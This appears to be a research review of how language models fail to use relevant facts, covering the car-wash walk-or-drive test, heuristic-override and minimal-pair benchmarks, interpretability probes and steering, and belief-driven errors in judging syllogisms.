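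These models do far better on ordinary medical examinations. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports accuracies of 96.3% for GPT-5 and 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Japanese national medical examination. Their scores on MedEinst are low even for the unaltered cases, partly because Chen and colleagues kept only cases for which the source dataset gave the correct disease and its closest rival probabilities less than half a percentage point apart.

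This selection also makes the errors harder to interpret. If the original disease was barely more likely than its rival, a model may repeat it because it lacks knowledge of which findings separate the two diseases, not because of a strong habit. The researchers didn't test that knowledge separately. In more than 35% of the errors they examined, GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding. In the others, it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little or explained it away. A model could ignore a finding because of mental set, or equally because it lacks the knowledge that the finding matters.

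Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable because they have learned stronger expectations, but their results are mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have high bias trap rates, while the largest Qwen3 model has a lower rate (43.3%) than the smallest one tested (54.2%).

### Easy questions in late 2026

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 newer models, at the highest reasoning setting they evaluated, on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which may change the names, the order of the clauses or the details of a picture. At least three of four human raters had to solve the original without tools. At least one model from an earlier panel also had to get each question wrong at least once, so the benchmark isn't a sample of everyday use.

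Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The family's score is the product of these values for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It has 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

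The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92.4%. A change of wording often determined whether a model answered correctly. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 on the other three questions combined.

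About 8% of these wrong answers fell into a category that includes accepting a false premise and giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition. Errors in reading pictures accounted for 73%, and more than half of the questions included a picture. A language model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Kelly and colleagues don't say how many questions contained a changed condition, so the 8% doesn't show how often such a change misleads a model.

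Newer models are more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the riddle experiment, answered 83.6% of these questions correctly on a single try and had a family score of 43.6%. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 95.6% and 80.5%. Part of the gap arises because the questions were selected using the failures of a panel of models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the riddle scores probably overstate the problem in current models, because they come from older models that mostly answered without reasoning.

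People also give familiar answers to changed questions. When one draft question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human raters named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three raters solved, so their benchmark leaves out the changed questions that people, as well as models, tend to get wrong.

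## Why does a model follow a rule of thumb when an unstated fact overrules it?

A request for everyday advice, unlike an altered riddle, often leaves out the fact that decides the answer. In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking.

The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The usual wrong answer is to walk, because walking 50 metres is quick, saves fuel and pollutes less than driving. This rule of thumb is sound for most short trips, but the model misapplies it to one whose purpose is to get the car somewhere.

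In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the AI company Opper. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Eleven chose correctly on the first attempt. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, only five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right.

Some wrong answers included the unstated fact that the car has to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but then recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. In ten further attempts it gave the same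 argument but recommended walking every time. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken the car's location into account.

### Is it a fair question?

Some people blamed the question rather than the models. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "Stupid and unclear example". The complaint has some merit, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive normally has a choice. A reader might therefore suppose the car is already at the car wash. A model could ask what the user meant, but IBM researchers Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky told the company's magazine that users would soon tire of a model that kept asking.

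Many people also get the question wrong. The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same forced choice for Wunderlich, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten attempts. Some of the other 28.5% may have tapped a button without reading carefully, but the result still contradicts the claim that anyone would see the answer at once.

People leave things out all the time, so questions that depend on an unstated fact are less odd than they may seem. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 400 requests for help based on human rights reports, draws on the linguistic principle that speakers say only as much as they think the listener needs. A refugee without papers may ask how to treat a burn without mentioning the legal status that rules out the obvious advice. This is harder than the car wash question because a model can infer someone's legal status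 only if the request hints at it, while the need for a car at a car wash is common knowledge. A model that fails to use common knowledge is unlikely to do well with hints.

### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the short distance affects the choice. They used seven open models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, because open models allow researchers to read the exact probability of each possible next word. After the question, they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

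s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. At +4.9, for example, walking is about 130 times as probable as driving.

They then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows, because walking makes sense for short trips and driving for long ones. For the car wash, a model that fully applied the requirement would favour driving at every distance.

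None of the seven models treated the two trips that differently. The car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores and were lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car at the car wash shortened the distance at which the model first favoured driving from 5 kilometres to 2, but it should have made the model favour driving at every distance.

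Six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This is better evidence than the correlation between the two curves, which Li and colleagues emphasise. The correlation was at least 0.80 for every model, including when a petrol station or a tyre shop replaced the car wash, but any two curves that fall with distance will correlate fairly strongly.

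The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak general preference for walking, since the model scored only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. Even a small effect from the car wash was enough to make it favour driving.

But GPT-OSS-120B does badly when it writes out an answer. It chose driving in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, and it was the weakest of 14 models in a larger test by Li and colleagues. The sweeps measure the model's preference before it has written any reasoning, so they don't necessarily predict its full answer.

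### More errands, same mistake

The larger test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), contains 500 prompts. In 142 of them, a rule of thumb points one way and an unstated requirement points the other. The rest include rewrites without the requirement and versions in which the misleading cue is stronger or weaker. Li and colleagues sorted the requirements into five kinds:

- presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash
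- capability: the chosen means must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa on foot
- validity: a precondition must hold, which rules out driving on a flat tyre
- scope: the business must offer the service, which rules out tyre repair at some petrol stations
- procedure: a step or time window matters, as when a shop is closed

On average, the 14 models answered 84.2% of the 142 prompts correctly. They scored 61.5% on prompts where an object had to be present, the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, and between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one, which fits the results of the distance sweeps.

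*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a separate benchmark of 100 short puzzles in 20 categories, shows the same weakness. One category, "implicit physical constraint", includes a question about whether to walk or sail to a repair dock when the boat needs repairing. The eight Claude and GPT models tested averaged 40.0% in this category, tied for the lowest of any, although Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73%.

Tang also compared two models with and without extended thinking. In this category, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. These differences are too small to mean much. The category has five questions, and the published totals imply three attempts at each, although the paper's text gives ten. With 15 answers per model, GPT-5.4 gained two correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 lost one. Tang has no human results, so the claim that the questions are trivially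 easy for people is an assumption.

### Why the trick question flatters a cautious model

In both benchmarks, the correct answer is usually the cautious option, the one that respects the hidden requirement. A model can choose it for a bad reason. For example, a model that has learned to recommend driving in every walk-or-drive question will get the car wash question right, but it will also recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there.

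To separate the two kinds of model, Li and colleagues built a third test, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ by a small edit that removes the requirement and reverses the best choice. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can carry easily. The two prompts in a pair differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word.

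Five people rated each version. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They kept 100 of the 141 candidate pairs. This selection also weakens the objection that the pairs are odd, since ordinary readers had to find the answer clear.

Let pA be the share of trials in which a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and pR the share in which it does so when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

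S = pA − pR

Claude Opus 4.6 has a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A perfectly selective model scores 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 0 because both values are 1.00, and a model that always recommends walking also scores 0.

The same figures show how much the trick question alone exaggerates a model's ability. Average accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, or 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its accuracy on the trick versions is 1.00, which is 0.09 too high. In general, the exaggeration is

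pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

The brackets contain the rate of needless caution minus the rate of missed requirements, so testing only the trick versions overstates the accuracy of any model that is needlessly cautious more often than it misses a requirement. For the model that always drives, the formula gives ½ (1 − 0) = 0.50, because the model scores 100% on the trick versions but its real accuracy is 50%.

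Li and colleagues ran the test on ten models in July 2026, and each model answered every version seven times. S in the table comes from unrounded figures.

| Model | pA (requirement applies) | pR (requirement removed) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
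| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on the trick versions but comes fourth in selectivity, behind DeepSeek R1, which missed 4% of the requirements. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

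Misapplying a fact can also make a model needlessly cautious. A drive-through car wash requires a vehicle, for example, but that doesn't matter to someone buying a gift card. Walking to the car wash to get a car cleaned leaves it dirty, while driving 50 metres for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. Selectivity gives both errors the same weight, so a user who cares mainly about getting the job done might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1.

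The two errors also occur in different places. The next table shows averages for the ten models.

| Kind of requirement | Pairs | pA | pR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 16 | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | 22 | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | 21 | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | 24 | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | 17 | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Needless caution is about equally common across all types of question, but missed requirements are concentrated in the car wash type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving in only 46% of trials on average.

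Nobody has shown why the presence requirement is so hard for models. One plausible reason is that the other requirements concern the option that the rule of thumb favours, such as the sofa being too heavy or the shop being closed. The presence requirement concerns the purpose of the trip, so a model that only compares the two means of transport misses it.

### Does the model know that the car must be there?

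The model almost certainly knows the unstated fact, in the ordinary sense of knowing. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with no other instructions, and it recommended walking every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question is leading, as Jo concedes, but a model that didn't know the car had to be at the car wash could hardly have used the hint so reliably.

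In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, a companion to the first study, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) make the stronger claim that the model represents the requirement internally while giving the wrong answer, but that this information does not affect its choice. They tested this on two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

They first used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values. At each layer, they trained a probe on the values at the last token of the prompt to tell prompts with the requirement from prompts without it. They then tested it on scenarios it hadn't been trained on, where guessing would score 50%. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the probe's output was only weakly correlated with how much each model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22).

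A high probe score shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different internal values, which could be because they are worded differently. The companion study by Li, Krishnan and Padman also uses the name CORE100, but its pairs are almost certainly the older, looser ones. Its scenarios came from HOB, and its data were collected in May 2026, before Li and colleagues registered their plan for the validated pairs in July. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the constraint-free prompts was also similar, at 86.8% in the companion study and 87.4% in HOB.

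When Li and colleagues audited 100 of HOB's pairs, only four met their standard for minimal pairs. The two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average. In one pair, one version mentions a road trip and the other mentions a gift card for a friend's birthday. A probe could learn that prompts of a certain length, or with certain words, usually have no hidden requirement. Testing the probe on new scenarios doesn't rule this out, because all the rewrites may share the same habits of wording.

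The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. The probes already reached 80.0% at layer 3 of Qwen3-14B and 82.0% at layer 2 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the model has had few layers in which to compute anything beyond the wording. These results don't prove the explanation, and retraining the probes on the validated pairs would be a fairer test. Even then, a probe might detect only that the prompt is about washing a car rather than buying a gift card, and not whether the model represents the conclusion that the car has to make the trip.

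### Copying the requirement into the model

The second tool, activation patching, tests for cause and effect. The researchers ran a version of each prompt that stated the requirement and saved the internal values for its last token at the layer where the probe worked best. They ran the original prompt, swapped in the saved values at the same point, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right answer.

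They measured the shift in nats, the units of a natural logarithm. The shift was +6.4 nats in Qwen3-14B, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 590. It was −0.07 nats in GPT-OSS-20B, which is effectively zero. When they patched the same values into the constraint-free prompts, the preference for the right answer fell by only 0.84 nats in Qwen3-14B and barely changed in GPT-OSS-20B.

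The Qwen3-14B result shows that this model can use the requirement once the information is in the right place. The small effect on constraint-free prompts also suggests that the patch didn't just push the model towards the cautious option. But the copied values came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so the patch supplied the missing fact. It can't show that the fact was already present when the model answered the original question. Even before patching, Qwen3-14B favoured the right answer by 1.4 nats on average.

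The GPT-OSS-20B result is harder to interpret. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it, though they acknowledge that patching one layer may have missed the place where it does. A negative result at one layer and one token is consistent with both explanations.

### Models that notice the problem and carry on

The models' own answers also provide evidence that they have knowledge they don't use. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks, each obscured by numbers that could prompt a calculation. One task was to carry water in a slotted spoon, and another was to fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station. In some answers, the models pointed out the problem and then gave a plan anyway.

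The researchers took wrong answers of this kind from four models and asked the questions again in other ways. When they revealed the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without the task, more than 90% of each model's answers became correct. They conclude that the failures come from suppressed knowledge, not missing knowledge.

The researchers retested only cases in which the model had mentioned the problem, and so had already shown that it knew the relevant fact. Claude Opus 4.6 gave such answers to 13.2% of the tasks. It carried out another 41.1% without objection, and the researchers didn't test whether it knew the relevant facts in those cases. It probably did, because the facts are so ordinary, but this means the researchers didn't retest the most common kind of failure.

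In a broader check, CORE-100, Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the requirement, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry, and compared it with an irrelevant clause of the same length, such as that the couch had a light gray cover. The useful clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, by 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and by 11 for Qwen3-32B. With the useful clause, all ten models chose correctly in at least 95% of trials. So the models can nearly always act on the requirement when the prompt states it, and most of their difficulty is in recalling it or giving it enough weight, though this experiment doesn't separate those two causes.

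### Prompts that ask for the missing step

A better prompt might help a model use knowledge it already has. In Jo's tests, the most effective single addition to the prompt was STAR, a job-interview method in which the model writes down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. This raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 85% over 20 attempts. Telling the model instead that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway raised it only to 30%. Using both raised it to 95%.

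How the model states the task seems to be what matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful attempts with STAR alone, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Jo argues that once the model has written "car" as the thing to be moved, its later text follows from that. The evidence is only a correlation within one condition, but it fits the poor result from supplying facts about the car, which the model could read and then ignore.

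The STAR instructions may not fix the error in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the instructions alone produced the right answer in all 100 attempts. Inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a deployed product, they produced it in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. Only two of those six right answers also mentioned that the car had to be there, according to an automatic phrase search that may have missed some.

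Neither study included a question in which walking was correct, so an instruction that just made the model recommend driving would have scored equally well. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 by trying three instructions on each of four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised selectivity by 0.04, the only reliable improvement among the 12 combinations. Six of the estimated changes were negative.

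A fourth instruction was for the models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With it, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option needlessly in 43% of trials instead of 12%, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on the trick versions hardly changed, so a test without the other version in each pair would not have revealed the increase in needless caution.

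An overall score can rise even when a model does worse on the prompts an instruction was meant to help with. On HOB, an instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. All of the gain came from the constraint-free prompts. On the prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction targeted, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

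Jo's success and the failure on CORE-100 may partly reflect how much room each model had to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed Jo's question every time, while most models in CORE-100 already noticed most of the requirements. But this can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its presence trials without any added instruction, and none of the instructions raised its accuracy on the trick versions by more than half a point. Jo's order of steps may work better than the instructions Li and colleagues tried, or it may work only for some models.

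### Did thinking ruin the easy answers?

In the companion study, Li, Krishnan and Padman gave ten models the same kinds of instruction and found much worse side effects. Accuracy on the constraint-free prompts fell by 28 to 65 points, while accuracy on the trick prompts changed by at most 11 points. They then gave four models thinking budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens, which limit how much a model can reason before it answers. The table gives accuracy on the constraint-free prompts.

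| Model | Default settings | With a thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | −2% to 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76% | 17% to 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 19% to 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 17% to 22% |

Taken at face value, thinking makes a model assume that a hidden requirement applies almost everywhere. The size of the budget made little difference.

The DeepSeek R1 row shows that something else is wrong. According to the study's appendix, R1 has no budget setting, so the requested budget had no effect. R1 also writes a reasoning trace by default. The default runs and the budget runs should therefore have given about the same result, but the reported accuracy fell by more than 55 points. In the first study, R1 with its default reasoning made needlessly cautious choices in only 12% of constraint-free trials.

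The results for the instructions conflict in the same way. Asking R1 to think step by step lowered its constraint-free accuracy by 57 points in the companion study and by about one point in the first study. In the companion study, R1's accuracy was between 17% and 25% across all four instructions and all four budgets. It would be strange for such different treatments, some of which changed nothing, to have almost the same effect.

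A fault in the grading would explain this pattern. Li and colleagues gave an automatic judge, GPT-5.4, 120 answers to constraint-free versions of questions, with instructions that still described the requirement from the other version. The judge marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong, so the measured accuracy would have been less than 1% when the true figure was 80%. It made no mistakes when its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response.

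The companion study used Qwen3-32B as an automatic judge for all its results. In HOB, the judge's instructions included a note that the requirement had been removed. If the later runs in the companion study omitted this note, the judge would have marked many correct answers as wrong. Nobody has confirmed this, and an error elsewhere in the processing is also possible. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy of −2% is impossible, which points to some kind of error. Li, Krishnan and Padman plan to release the models' full answers, and marking them again would settle whether the judge marked correct answers as wrong.

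Until then, the companion study can't show that thinking harms the constraint-free answers. The first study doesn't show that thinking is harmless either, because Li and colleagues didn't vary the thinking budget.

The same doubt applies to the companion study's account of how the instructions work. Li, Krishnan and Padman report that at least 91% of the correct answers mentioned the requirement, and conclude that the instructions help by prompting models to mention it. But 84% to 96% of all answers mentioned it, so we would expect a high share among the correct ones anyway. Answers that mentioned it were also marked correct more often, but that comparison depends on the disputed marks.

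### Newer models

The most recent models with published results on this kind of question are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the hidden problem and declined to give a plan for 54.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5%. These were the two highest scores among the 12 models, and eight of the others scored below 30%.

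These low scores don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues discarded or rewrote any task that a strong model handled correctly and kept the versions that produced failures. They also included no feasible tasks, so a model that objected to everything, with a plausible reason each time, would have scored well. Three added instructions to check whether a task is feasible raised the scores substantially, but without feasible tasks, the results can't show whether the instructions also led to needless objections.

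The better models' results are more favourable on CORE-100. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in every presence trial, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so in 96%. On short multiple-choice questions, these four now rarely make the original mistake and are more often needlessly cautious. No published study has yet tested the models of late 2026 on such pairs. One of those models, GPT-6.2 Astra, did very well on the easy questions of Kelly and colleagues.

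Researchers can no longer learn much about new models from the original question. Danilevsky told IBM that the question had stopped working because models had learned it from online discussions. A model that has learned only that the answer is "drive" may also recommend driving to the person who wants a gift card.

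## Can true beliefs spoil reasoning from given premises?

A model can answer the car wash question only by using a fact that the prompt leaves out. In a logic exercise, the model must instead reason from the stated premises and set aside whatever else it knows. Even a true belief can then cause a wrong answer, because the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether it is true.

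### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion would have to be true whenever both premises were true. It is believable if the conclusion is true in the real world. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give examples that separate the two properties:

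- Valid but unbelievable: All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- Invalid but believable: All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

If all mammals walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales walk, even though they don't. Roses are flowers, but this doesn't follow from the premises that all flowers need water and roses need water, because many other things need water too. The flaw is easier to see when the same form of argument leads to a false conclusion, as when someone infers that mice are insects because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen.

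A model that accepts the argument about roses because roses really are flowers has misapplied a true fact. The content effect is the general tendency for judgements of validity to drift toward what the reasoner already believes. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measure it by comparing a model's accuracy (A) on four groups of arguments:

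CE = ½ [(A valid, believable − A valid, unbelievable) + (A invalid, unbelievable − A invalid, believable)]

A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that it decides every answer.

### Early results with models and people

The standard early study is *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), in which Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three tasks to people and to five models from the Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 families. These models are now long out of date.

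In the simplest task, the participant had to complete an inference such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The right choice was "seas are smaller than puddles". In the second task, the participant had to judge whether syllogisms were valid.

The third was the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct cards to turn over are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The logic is the same, but people readily see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

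The size of the content effect depended on the task. Lampinen and colleagues detected no significant effect on accuracy in the simple inferences, where both people and models did well. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were significantly more accurate when belief agreed with logic. The tendency to accept believable conclusions was generally stronger than the tendency to reject unbelievable ones. A 1983 experiment had found the same in people, who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

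In the Wason task, three models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The other two also did better, but the difference fell just short of significance. The models generally outperformed the people. Only the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on the realistic rules.

Lampinen and colleagues scored the models by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, so the models wrote no reasoning trace, though later studies had models write one.

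### Does the effect survive step-by-step reasoning?

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table shows the accuracy of two open models on the syllogisms reserved for testing, both when they answered immediately and when they reasoned step by step.

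| Arguments | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

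When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, the effect was ½ [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or about 35 percentage points. Reasoning removed most of the effect in both models, and nearly all of it in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, reports that models prompted to reason step by step often end up defending the believable answer in their traces, even though the prompt told them to ignore plausibility. The study limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room for careful checking.

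Results from Poddar and colleagues suggest that the effect had almost vanished in the best models by late 2025. They tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found that accuracy was on average 10.8 points higher when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, the gap was less than 2 points, and each judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly.

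The larger gaps in that study are hard to interpret. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where belief and logic "agree" are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they "conflict" are valid. A model that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of 52 points even if belief had no influence on its answers. The reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking had a gap of 28 points, but it also rejected 57% of the valid arguments. Rejecting valid arguments at that rate would by itself produce a gap of about 30 points, so the model's score is not evidence of a content effect.

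The effect also appears in other kinds of reasoning. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on six collections of logic problems. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it contradicted them, although the researchers had instructed the models to rely only on the premises. Negation widened the gap, to more than 30 points for arguments of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B", but longer chains of inference did not.

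*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which models must revise conclusions as new evidence arrives, found a significant bias toward prior beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Switching on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

### Reducing the effect from inside the model

To find out why belief affects judgements of validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at the models' internal values just before the answer. They averaged the values for arguments that a model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. The difference is a direction that represents "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, using the model's judgements of single statements.

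The "true" and "valid" directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For two control concepts, the similarity to "valid" stayed between -0.17 and 0.17. Shifting the models' internal values along the "true" direction reversed many judgements of validity in some late layers, which is causal evidence that the two judgements partly rely on the same internal processes. But the directions were just as similar when the models reasoned step by step, so this overlap can't by itself explain why reasoning reduced the content effect.

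The researchers then tried activation steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values while it runs. They used the average difference between those values when the model judges validity and when it judges truth, multiplied by 1.5. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, because steering mostly spread its errors more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

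Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested a different steering direction on about 16,000 syllogisms. They computed it by subtracting a model's internal values on belief-driven errors from its values on correct judgements. With the best steering strength, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 78.3% to 85.1%, and its content effect, on a percentage scale, fell from 30.8 to 14.0. Without worked examples in the prompt, two of the eight models did best with no steering.

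Two other models did best when the researchers subtracted the direction rather than added it, which is unexpected if the direction shifts a model from relying on belief to relying on logic. The direction may partly push a model toward answering "valid" or "invalid" whatever the argument, since Valentino and colleagues found that reversing its sign raised accuracy on one kind of argument, valid or invalid, and lowered it on the other.

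Their solution was to choose the sign separately for each argument. The method finds the stored examples whose internal values are most similar to those of the new argument, and uses the majority label among them to predict whether the argument is valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points in models that had not responded to fixed steering. However, some of the gain probably comes from the stored examples' correct labels, which provide separate evidence about the question the model has to answer.

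### Keeping the content away from the logic

Researchers can also remove the content before the model judges the argument. The organisers of a 2026 research competition, SemEval Task 11, supplied 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, and scored entries on both accuracy and content effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that replaces the content with an abstract structure. A model has no beliefs about whether all A are B, and the content effect fell substantially. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an ensemble of models votes on each argument, and a formal logic program decides when the vote is as close as three to two. Believability doesn't affect the program's verdict, but the verdict still depends on a correct translation of the sentences into symbols.

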